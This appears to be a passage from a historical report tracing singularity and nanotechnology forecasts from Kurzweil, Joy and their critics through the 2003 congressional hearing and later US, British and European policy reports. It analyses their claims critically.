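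The reply gives a reason to expect further inventions, but no estimate of how long they will take. Suppose each method improves computers a thousandfold before it levels off. If every method takes 20 years, computers improve by a steady 41 percent a year. If the first takes 20 years, the second 40 and the third 80, annual growth falls from 41 percent to 19 percent and then 9 percent, even though a new method always follows. Computing kept its pace through four changes of method in the twentieth century, which is some evidence that it would do so through the next, but that is a short record from which to derive a law covering all of evolution.

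### Six epochs, and the job of the nanobots

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the same process back to the Big Bang and forward to the fate of the universe. He divided it into six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology and DNA | Genes |
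| 3. Brains | Nervous systems that detect and store patterns |
| 4. Technology | Machines, and eventually computers |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines working as one |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy rearranged for computing |

The singularity begins with the fifth epoch and spreads beyond the Earth in the sixth. The list presents two predictions in the same way as four descriptions of the past. It also joins processes that work quite differently. Natural selection keeps whatever happens to reproduce, while engineers choose a design for a purpose and can borrow from any other design. Kurzweil offered, as evidence that these processes form one curve, a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer, which other researchers later tested.

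Nanotechnology makes the fifth epoch possible. Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by about 2023. He recognized that hardware alone would not be intelligent, and proposed to get the software by copying the brain's design. Around 2030, billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, would travel through the capillaries and scan every connection from close up. Others would stay in the brain until told to leave. They could replace the signals from the senses with a virtual world, or link neurons to each other and to outside computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed the same size, so before long most human thinking would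 happen in the machines.

Kurzweil based his date for nanobots partly on a trend toward smaller devices, which by his estimate were shrinking in length by a factor of 5.6 per decade. At that rate, a robot one millimetre across would shrink to the width of a red blood cell in a little under thirty years. But the trend came from devices such as circuits, which don't have to move through the body, find power or avoid the immune system. Kurzweil called nanotechnology "the inevitable end result" of miniaturization, which is reasonable if nanotechnology means making small structures. It does not follow that anyone will build working robots of that size, let alone robots that copy themselves, which he thought would be the cheapest way to produce nanobots by the billion.

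### Can a smooth curve have a rupture in it?

Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". A few paragraphs later he wrote that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". He reconciled the two claims by explaining that growth rates would stay finite, but the change would look like a sudden break to people with unimproved brains because they could not follow it. People who had merged with the machines could keep up.

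Vinge, by contrast, expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to throw out the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. Kurzweil quotes Vinge's passage on this at the head of the section where he says that nothing discontinuous will occur. Both men expected machines to improve their own designs, but Kurzweil thought this would continue the old trend after human brains became too slow to sustain it, while Vinge saw it as the reason to stop trusting that trend.

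The word "singularity" can cover both Kurzweil's and Vinge's views only if it means a change so large that people at the time can't follow it, and implies nothing about forecasting. On Kurzweil's account, a careful observer could predict the whole change by extending the earlier trend, so in this report's terms there would be no discontinuity. On Vinge's account, extending the trend stops being useful when people most need a forecast.

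A smooth curve also doesn't single out a date. Kurzweil often spoke of the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, and thought the world was reaching it. But the position of the knee depends on how many years the graph covers. If a graph shows growth of 10 percent a year over a century, the line stays near the bottom until about year 70, but if it covers two centuries, the line stays there until about year 170 and the earlier knee is invisible. Kurzweil's dates become meaningful when he compares computers with human brains, as when he predicts that a thousand dollars of computing will match one brain, or around 2049 all of them. Those thresholds are defined by human ability, so he still needed something much like Vinge's event to identify which part of his continuous curve mattered.

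### How Joy became worried

Joy had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had co-founded Sun. In the autumn of 1998 he and Kurzweil spoke at the same technology conference, and Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle in the hotel bar. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) recalled that he had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming book, and after reading it Joy felt sure that it understated the chance of a bad outcome.

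The passage that troubled Joy most predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society was too complicated for anyone to run without them and turning them off would be suicide. If people did keep control, a small elite would have it, and everyone else would be superfluous. When he turned the page, Joy discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

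Joy had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, and nothing he built had ever seemed close to thinking. He had also expected chips to stop improving around 2010. Then in 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy now expected progress to continue at the rate of Moore's law for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, computers would be a million times as powerful, which would be enough for the robots Kurzweil predicted.

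The same news revived Joy's fear of Drexler's assemblers. Conversations with physicists around 1990 had persuaded him that they might never work, but he now thought the breakthrough quite likely within twenty years. By 2020, nobody had built one. The news was weak evidence for assemblers, because a molecule in a circuit has to carry a signal, while an assembler has to pick up atoms, put them in the right place and let go.

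The word "singularity" does not appear in Joy's essay or its notes. He took the forecast of computing power and the robots from Kurzweil, but not the theory of history. Most of his argument does not depend on the forecast or the robots, because an engineered plague or a runaway replicator could kill people even if machines never became cleverer than they were in 2000.

### Why a replicator is worse than a bomb

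Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR because the products of each might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Unlike a bomb, whose maximum damage is set when it is built, a replicator can keep causing damage for as long as it finds material and avoids being stopped.

Joy also argued that GNR weapons would be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials, closely guarded information and a large industrial effort. Joy expected GNR weapons to need only knowledge, which is easy to copy and impossible to take back. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give individuals a power that only states had possessed. Companies were also developing GNR for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could at least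 try to keep them there.

Replication and easy access are separate properties, and Joy's three technologies have them in different degrees. His case is most convincing for germs, which already replicate and which a small group with the right skills might alter. A robot that could reproduce would need mines, chip factories and power stations, or something that did the work of all three. Freitas argued in the same year that a free-living nanoscale replicator would take a long design effort, and he therefore thought an accident highly unlikely. Joy believed that a simple laboratory accident could produce gray goo, but he gave little argument for this beyond Drexler's old warning. His phrase "knowledge alone" is also too strong, because two large conditions, a working design and equipment in common use, would have to be met before knowledge could be all that is missing.

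Joy still drew a lesson from the atomic bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos began their work because they feared Hitler would build one first. They continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum. He saw the same momentum in GNR, even though there was no enemy to justify it.

### Moravec's mammals

To show what robots might do to people, Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Robot* compares robots to an invading species. Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which he described as a continent of marsupials cut off by the sea until the isthmus of Panama rose. Placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, then eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec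 argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market.

Palaeontologists describe a much more complicated history. South America already had many placental mammals before the bridge formed, including sloths, anteaters, armadillos, several groups of hoofed animals, and monkeys and rodents whose ancestors had crossed the ocean from Africa. Most estimates suggest the bridge was complete about three million years ago, but some animals crossed earlier, and the exchange went on for millions of years. Southern animals also went north, and armadillos, porcupines and opossums live in North America today. The large pouched predators of the south seem to have died out before the big cats arrived, in which case the cats can't have outcompeted them.

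Moravec was right that the exchange was lopsided, since northern groups did much better in the south than southern groups did in the north. In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Carrillo and colleagues (2020) used the fossil record to trace the imbalance to high extinction among mammals of South American origin, which left fewer southern groups to spread north. This confirms heavy southern losses but doesn't show that competition caused them. New predators and a changing climate could also have caused the losses, and fossils seldom separate these causes cleanly.

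Moravec's measure of superiority also doesn't predict which animals survived. South America's native hoofed mammals were placentals and all are extinct, while more than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, are still alive. If "superior" means only "the one that survived", his rule is true by definition and can't be used to forecast anything about robots.

Part of the comparison holds. A species that has lived somewhere for millions of years can still be vulnerable to newcomers, and introduced species have caused many extinctions, especially on islands. The cause is usually a predator, such as a rat, cat or snake, and much less often a competitor. The outcome also depends heavily on circumstances. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, gives the example of a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums and spread across the floor of the Mediterranean,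 where the habitat suited it and nothing ate it. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can organize a response, and artificial replicators would depend at first on conditions that people provide.

Moravec's argument about markets does not depend on the comparison with mammals. Suppose a hectare of land yields $2,000 worth of food a year, and a robot company could earn $200,000 from covering it with solar panels. The company will outbid the farmer, and if this happens everywhere, food becomes very expensive. People who own land or shares in the company may be rich. Those who have only their labor to sell, in a world where robots work for less, may not be able to afford food. The outcome depends on who owns things and what the law requires. Unlike the marsupials, humans have governments, and Moravec himself pointed out that these could tax the robot industries and keep the human population "in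 high style", perhaps for a long while.

### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy considered two alternatives before he proposed relinquishment. The first was to scatter into space, but he asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and thought the danger might follow those who left. The second was to build defenses, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system can attack the body. He thought defenses against genetic engineering and robotics posed similar difficulties.

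That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, reasoning that they were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, Joy wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, covering companies and computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that this would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

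The biological weapons precedent supports less than Joy asked for. The United States gave up a class of weapons, but its researchers could still study the same germs to make vaccines. Joy wanted to restrict knowledge that had large peaceful uses, and he acknowledged that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into civilian and military parts. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after signing it. Joy's hope of verifying a much wider ban therefore depended on methods that had not yet worked for the narrower one. He was more convincing about why the United States had acted. If a weapon is hard to create and easy to copy, the country best able to create it has a selfish reason not to.

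### Kurzweil's reply: give up less, defend more

Kurzweil and Joy agreed on more than their frequent joint appearances as optimist and pessimist suggest. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil took Joy's side and put them about twenty-five years off. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", a grim estimate for an optimist because it allows for an almost one-in-two chance of failure.

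Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about what to do. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) answered that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. He gave his reasons in his 2001 essay. He argued that a ban on a whole field would deny treatment to people with cancer and ruin the economy of any country that observed it. He also expected a ban to push research underground, where the least responsible people would become the experts. He thought nanotechnology was especially hard to ban because it was the work of countless separate projects, all making things smaller for their own purposes.

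Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", which would keep the building instructions out of the replicator. Each machine would receive them from a secure central computer, and copying would stop if the computer stopped sending them. Living cells can't work this way, because every cell carries its own DNA.

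These rules deal well with accidents. If a technician drops a flask, a machine that needs broadcast instructions and a bath of special chemicals can't get out of control. The rules don't stop someone who ignores them and builds the instructions into the machine, so Kurzweil relied on defensive technology for that case. He gave the example of computer viruses, which people had once feared would destroy the networks they infected. Antivirus software had kept the damage to a small fraction of what computers were worth. He added that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, people release them more freely and defend against them less seriously than they would if lives were at stake.

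The example leaves out what made the defense possible. Programmers learned from thousands of attacks, each of which left most computers working, and the owner of an infected machine could switch it off and restore the files, whereas a population has no backup to restore after a plague. In a statement carried in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil called the development of defenses a race to which there was no alternative. The defenders could lose that race, and the only reason he gave for expecting them to stay ahead was that they had done so before.

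Others rejected relinquishment more bluntly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More, a philosopher prominent among the Extropians, pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing it would create a dystopia. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts a reply by the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. He argued that people still can't agree whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge technologies that don't exist yet. This is a fair objection to banning whole fields, but it has less force against narrow bans, because people who can't judge a whole field can still be quite sure that a specific project, such as making smallpox more transmissible,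 is bad.

### Brown and Duguid: the brakes Joy could not see

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written a book together on the social side of information technology, thought Joy and the optimists both made the mistake of projecting a technology's future in isolation, whether they welcomed or feared the result. Brown and Duguid recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat every house and power every car. As late as 1974, experts expected 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about a hundred. Costs, protests, regulators and rival industries had limited nuclear power's growth.

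Their recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought its spread was unstoppable. Within a few years, groups in Europe had put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way, protesters in India had attacked companies that sold the seeds, and the industry was struggling to overcome consumers' distaste for its products. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and faced costs of hundreds of millions after it turned up where it should not have been. On this evidence, Joy was wrong to say that the world had "no brakes".

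But these checks worked mainly on companies. Shoppers can refuse a company's product and regulators can fine the company, but neither has much hold over a secret weapons program or a lone biologist, the threats Joy feared. The nuclear institutions that Brown and Duguid admired came after Hiroshima, and a replicator's first disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. Joy had made a similar complaint about the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which he thought had begun some fifteen years too late.

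Brown and Duguid's forecasts about machines have held up less well than their sociology. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning ability of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines now converse fluently, write software and prove theorems. Joy had given too little weight to society, but Brown and Duguid assumed that technology would continue to progress slowly because it had in the past, which was much the same error they had accused others of making.

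Brown and Duguid also warned against overreacting. Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and the food supply only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but his reasoning had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Fear of replicators might similarly be used to justify restricting civil liberties. Brown and Duguid still hoped that Joy's warning would lead people to act and so prove him wrong. When a predicted disaster does not happen, it can be hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or people acted on it.

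### Cascio: let everyone see the plans

The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Joy in April 2000. Cascio (2004) wrote in *Open the Future* that Joy had called there for a top-down international regime to control the new technologies, much as governments had tried to control nuclear weapons. Cascio thought such a regime would give secretive agencies and large companies control of the technologies, and that countries would cheat because each would fear a rival's lead more than the technology itself.

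Cascio wanted to publish the research. He reasoned that if knowledge is enough to build the weapon, it is also enough to build the defense, and that far more people want to defend than to attack. Open-source programmers already worked this way, with thousands of volunteers looking for flaws in code that anyone could read. He imagined air monitors sending their data to millions of home computers, which would identify a dangerous germ faster than a few government machines could. Meanwhile, any biologist with spare time could start on a treatment. He conceded that terrorists would read the same publications, but believed they would get the information anyway.

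Whether this works depends on how quickly a defense can follow an attack. A programmer can fix a software flaw in a day and send the fix around the world in an hour. A vaccine takes much longer to design, test, manufacture and inject. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month and a millionfold in two, so even if volunteers identify the germ on the first day, a vaccine may come far too late. Openness looks best for finding accidental flaws and monitoring governments and companies, and worst for the detailed recipe of something that spreads faster than people can respond, which was Joy's original concern.

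Cascio's essay also treats artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology as technologies of "a singularity", and describes Joy's proposal as one response to it. Joy had written about nearly the same technologies four years earlier without using the word "singularity".

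## 2001 to 2007: the singularity in nanotechnology policy

Forecasts of superhuman machines appeared in US nanotechnology policy several years before the word "singularity" did. A 2002 report sponsored by the National Science Foundation included predictions of brain implants and uploaded personalities. In April 2003 a congressman asked four witnesses how soon a machine would surpass human intelligence, and by December Congress had written that possibility into law. The word itself did not appear until 2007, when a congressional economist used it in a heading that included a date.

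### The 2002 report on converging technologies

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might combine. Officials came to call the four "converging technologies", or NBIC. Mihail Roco, who oversaw the government's nanotechnology program, and the sociologist William Bainbridge edited the results as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). They reasoned that cells, computer chips and new materials all depend on structures a few nanometres across, so better tools for working at that scale would help every field.

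The Extropians noticed how much of this resembled their own ideas. Damien Broderick, whose book about the singularity is called *The Spike*, joked on their email list that the report's main graphic was a spike, and regretted that the executive summary did not mention the singularity. A pseudonymous member, Zero Powers (2002), searched the whole document and replied in *Re: NSF report on Converging Technologies* that the rest did not mention it either. Zero Powers still thought the report surprisingly "extropian" for the federal government, and quoted a passage about brain implants, political rights for robots, and people who upload parts of their personalities to a "Solar System Wide Web".

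The same passage differs from Vernor Vinge's account in predicting that "the ultimate control will remain with humans and human society." It expects computers to surpass people in memory and speed, but only in actions that people have designed for them. In Vinge's account, people lose control of events because the machines are more intelligent than they are. The absence of the word "singularity" therefore reflects a real difference in views, at least here. One contributor went further and asked what human-like intelligence would become once it was free of the "human meat-machine" and could improve its own hardware, an idea close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

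The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* quotes that question as an example of speculation without any serious thought about the hazards of manipulating brains. The essay also objects to the practical proposals. Contributors wanted a national research program, and some wanted to overhaul the education system in preparation. Scientists and the government were also to make a focused effort to counter citizens' concerns. It was odd to start a public discussion by planning to overcome people's objections before hearing them.

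The ETC Group, an organization that campaigns on technology and poverty, called the plan the "Little BANG Theory", after bits, atoms, neurons and genes. It objected to how much control people would gain over matter, life, knowledge and even the "collective mind", and expected this to affect farming and the economies of both rich and poor countries. In making this criticism, the group accepted the promoters' forecast. If the technologies turned out to be slow, separate and disappointing, most of the promised benefits and the feared control would disappear.

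### Congress hears from four witnesses

On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social consequences of nanotechnology before voting on a bill to fund research. In the hearing charter, reproduced in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), the staff introduced the long-term dangers through two popular works. One was Bill Joy's essay, which they said many experts had dismissed as science fiction. The other was Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published the previous November, in which intelligent, self-replicating nanoscale robots evolve quickly and threaten people. The staff also called the possible toxicity of nanoparticles one of the more salient concerns.

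The National Science Foundation invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology in 2001, but few researchers applied and it funded none of the proposals. Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Science Committee, called gray goo the "most extravagant fear" about nanotechnology. He did not share that fear, but he worried that the debate itself might turn into gray goo.

Ray Kurzweil spoke first. In his written statement, he reused long stretches of his 2001 essay, including the prediction of 20,000 years of progress in one century, but left out the essay's passages on the singularity. No one used the word in the testimony or the discussion. Kurzweil still conveyed most of the idea, telling the committee that machine intelligence would vastly exceed biological intelligence well before the middle of the century and that nanobots in the brain would merge the two.

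He thought self-replication posed the gravest dangers, but that the immediate threat came from biology. Developers of drugs against engineered germs had to follow slow regulations, whereas "a bioterrorist does not need to put his 'innovations' through the FDA", the agency that approves medicines. He wanted faster approvals and much more money for antiviral drugs. For nanoparticles, he thought existing rules were broadly sufficient. He was also more candid about the limits of technical safeguards than in his exchanges with Joy. He wrote that a determined opponent could probably get around the encrypted instructions meant to keep replicators under control, much as people had already defeated the copy protection on music files.

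Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a center at Rice University on the biological and environmental effects of nanotechnology, thought nanobots distracted people from duller but more real problems. Anyone who had used sunscreen in the past year had probably put nanoscale ceramics on their skin, and nobody knew whether that mattered. Swallowing enough nanoscale silver turns people blue, even though a silver bracelet is harmless. Colvin reminded the committee that companies had adopted asbestos and DDT enthusiastically and faced the consequences years later.

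Colvin attributed the lack of knowledge to what scientists prefer to study, since most would rather cure cancer than discover that a new material causes it. When the Environmental Protection Agency asked for proposals, it received more than a hundred on applications of nanotechnology and only a handful on its environmental impact, where the grants were much smaller. Colvin guessed that less than 1 percent of the nearly $1 billion in federal nanotechnology money that year would go to studying social, ethical and environmental effects. She recommended 3 to 5 percent, as in the Human Genome Project, which would have meant $30 million to $50 million.

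Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, asked who would decide what nanotechnology was for. He argued that promoters like to call a technology inevitable because doing so makes everyone else's opinion irrelevant. Nuclear engineers and biotechnology companies had ignored the public while developing their products and then lost its support. Winner did not want Congress to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", because professional ethicists tend to become too friendly with the scientists they study and rarely say no. He proposed small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as juries are, who would hear from experts and write reports. They could begin by asking whether military nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial nanotechnology would create jobs or destroy them.

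Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, distinguished nanoparticles from molecular manufacturing and said that the latter would matter far more. She asked for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. She argued that fears about molecular manufacturing would keep affecting ordinary nanotechnology until someone settled whether it could work.

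| Witness | Most serious concern | Main request | Years until superhuman intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Self-replication, first in engineered germs | More spending on defenses | 26 |
| Colvin | Health and environmental effects of nanoparticles | 3 to 5 percent of the budget for impact studies | 45 |
| Winner | Irreversible harm | Citizens' panels | "I hope never" |
| Peterson | Deliberate abuse | A feasibility review | 25 to 30 |

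Peterson also argued that delay could be dangerous. In 2003 a project to achieve molecular manufacturing would have to be large, and therefore easy to watch. As laboratory tools improved around the world, smaller and better hidden groups could do the same work. She concluded that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded, open project, which could succeed in 10 to 15 years. But such a project would produce many of the tools and much of the knowledge that a hidden group would need. Her argument works only if these would have spread almost as fast anyway, and she offered no evidence that they would.

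### A small machine that copies itself

David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, asked why anybody should expect to build a small machine that could copy itself when nobody had built a large one. Kurzweil pointed to living cells, and Wu replied that engineers had not built those either. Kurzweil then said that manufacturing would have to include some form of replication because a useful product would need trillions of nanoscale devices, but this did not explain how an engineer would make a replicator.

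Peterson gave a better answer. Ordinary machine parts always have small flaws, but molecules of the same kind are identical, and each atom in them is either in the right place or the wrong one. A nanoscale machine could therefore have perfect parts, which would help with precision, but a replicator also needs energy, raw materials and instructions. Colvin observed that a replicator would have to perform several functions at once, and doubted that enough pieces would fit in a device that small.

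Winner also objected to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses. A computer virus stays inside computers, he said, while products of nanotechnology could enter people's bodies and the biosphere. He wanted researchers to test these products on a small scale first, in conditions where they could undo any harm. Kurzweil answered that nobody was proposing to release artificial replicators into nature. His answer applies to responsible engineers, but he had just told the committee that malicious people were the harder problem.

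### "Is that us?"

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, came closest to discussing the singularity at the hearing. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given people nuclear fusion. He said intelligence had last increased about 100,000 years ago, when Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, met the Neanderthals. He imagined a Neanderthal looking at the newcomers and asking, "Is that us?", and suggested that people might soon ask the same about their own creations.

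Sherman had arrived at a version of the comparison with the rise of humans, apparently independently of Vinge. Vinge compared people with the animals they had surpassed, while Sherman described a meeting between two kinds of human, one of which died out. Sherman's example therefore also resembles Hans Moravec's invading mammals. But modern humans reached Europe much later than Sherman said and shared it with Neanderthals for thousands of years, and researchers still disagree about whether a difference in intelligence contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. In 2010 geneticists found that most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

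Sherman then asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. Three gave numbers, which put the event between 2028 and 2048. He had advised them to choose a date so distant that nobody would hold them to it, so their answers are poor evidence of what they believed. Colvin's willingness to give a number at all is more telling, because she thought the replicators in most such scenarios were chemically untenable. She later said that such possibilities were too far away to study with much accuracy.

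Winner said that the public would be deeply distressed to learn that its taxes were paying for a successor to the human species. Kurzweil replied that the result would be an enhanced human species, and mentioned patients with Parkinson's disease who already had electronic brain implants. An implant that reduces a tremor is good evidence that electronics can work in the brain, but it hardly shows that later versions would leave people recognizably human.

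### Has technology shrunk as Kurzweil forecast?

Kurzweil's most precise forecast at the hearing concerned size. He repeated his estimate that electronic and mechanical technologies were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and concluded that most of technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate lengths halve about every four years, and volumes fall by a factor of about 176 in a decade. Between 2003 and 2026 the total reduction in length would be

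5.6^2.3 ≈ 53

The conclusion does not follow even if the rate holds. A part that measures 100 nanometres in 2026 would have measured about 5 micrometres in 2003, smaller than a red blood cell. Chips and some sensors had features of that size, but most products did not. Many products also have to fit human hands and bodies. At that rate, a steering wheel 40 centimetres across in 2003 would now measure less than 8 millimetres. Kurzweil meant the key features of a device, not its overall size, but many useful technologies have no key feature that people want to make fifty times smaller.

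Electronics, the best case for the forecast, shrank much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Neighboring transistor gates were roughly 260 nanometres apart in the most advanced chips of 2003 and are 45 to 50 nanometres apart in the most advanced chips today. (Names such as "2-nanometre process" are marketing labels, not measurements of the chip.) The distance has shrunk by a factor of five or six in more than twenty years, about as much as he predicted for ten. Chips kept improving in other ways, through new transistor shapes, stacked components and more specialized designs, but those gains don't make a nanobot easier to build. Mechanical devices lagged further behind the forecast, and the moving parts of a phone's motion sensor are still micrometres wide or larger.

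Nanoscale materials have done much better. The most widely used Covid-19 vaccines in Europe and the United States carry their genetic instructions in fatty particles about 100 nanometres across, and people have received billions of doses. Kurzweil could fairly count that as a success for medical nanotechnology. But chemists make those particles by mixing ingredients, and the particles cannot steer, compute or copy themselves.

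Colvin had warned at the hearing against assuming "that things are simply going to march smaller and smaller", because physical and chemical properties change between micrometres and nanometres and engineers have to rethink their designs. Kurzweil's curve measured only how small things had become, so it could not show whether they would behave the same way at the next size down.

### What reached the law

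The bill that Boehlert and his colleague Mike Honda introduced would have set up a research program on "societal and ethical concerns" and, where possible, combined it with the laboratory work. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, on 3 December 2003. It is much more specific than the original bill, and several of the additions match what the committee had heard in April.

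The Act names citizens' panels, which Winner had wanted, as one way for the program to obtain public input. Congress included environmental concerns alongside ethical and social ones, as Colvin had urged, but set no fixed share of the budget for them. By 2007 the program claimed to spend about $35 million a year on health and environmental risks, or between 2 and 3 percent of its total. That share was close to the bottom of Colvin's range, but hers was meant to cover social and ethical studies as well.

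Sherman's question also entered US law in 2003. Among the concerns that the program had to consider, Congress listed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The development of such intelligence is the central event in Vinge's account of the singularity. Congress also ordered a study of responsible development, with topics that included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. Most of these topics came directly from concerns that Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute had raised.

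Congress gave Peterson less than she wanted. It ordered a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do when a soap film or a crystal forms. Chemists already knew that this worked. Critics doubted Drexler's proposal, which was to place molecules by machine. A National Academies panel examined his ideas anyway in its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. This was sensible, but it left the feasibility of Drexler's proposal largely unresolved.

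### Britain and Europe in 2004

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice in June 2003, and they published their report in July 2004. Their main concern was the toxicity of free nanoparticles, which are not fixed in place and can therefore float in air or water. They recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, that laboratories and factories handle free nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that companies not release them to clean up polluted land until someone had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The academies discussed gray goo in an appendix. They had found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and Drexler told them that gray goo was the wrong issue to focus on.

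Scientists could follow this advice with the instruments they already had. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into mice and found that long, straight ones caused inflammation and scarring much like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Manufacturers could act on this result because they can choose the shape of the tubes they make. Nobody could run a comparable experiment on a replicator, because none existed. The academies' ranking therefore reflected what people could study and do something about in 2004 at least as much as the size of the possible harm.

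An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its own report on converging technologies the same year. Its rapporteur was the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who later attacked the habit of debating the ethics of remote possibilities. The group disliked the American emphasis on improving the performance of individuals. It preferred engineering *for* the mind, such as a hearing aid that filters out background noise, to engineering *of* the mind, such as an implant that changes how its owner thinks.

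The group wanted Europeans to choose a goal, such as better health care or cleaner energy, before asking which technologies should converge to reach it. Winner had made the same point to Congress when he complained about tools that "go out looking opportunistically for things to do". The European group also wanted social scientists and humanists to take part from the beginning. It considered who would set the agenda to be the most urgent question. It also worried about technology so deeply embedded in everyday surroundings that people would stop noticing it, making it hard to know who was watching them or who was responsible when something failed.

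Both reports responded to the American promoters but disputed different claims. The British academies doubted that the most dramatic machines would be built and focused on particles already on sale. The European group accepted that the technologies might be very powerful but denied that their direction was fixed. Its objection applies even if a forecast is right about what is technically possible, because people may still decide not to build it.

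### "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)"

The word "singularity" finally appears in the congressional Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2007). Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist on the committee's staff, adopted Roco's division of nanotechnology products into four generations and added a "possible fifth".

| Period | Generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
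| 2000–2005 | Passive nanostructures | Transparent sunscreen |
| 2005–2010 | Active nanostructures | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug |
| 2010–2015 | Systems of nanosystems | Networked "smart dust" that detects people |
| 2015–2020 | Molecular nanosystems | Devices that roam the body repairing DNA |
| 2020 and beyond | The Singularity | Products that now seem like science fiction |

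Roco's first generation consisted of products already on sale, and drugs carried in nanoparticles have been in use for years. The fourth generation has not arrived. The closest thing to its DNA-repairing devices is a treatment, first reported in patients in 2021, that uses fatty nanoparticles to carry gene-editing molecules to the liver. It makes one planned change in the cells it reaches and then breaks down, so it does not move through the body detecting and repairing damage.

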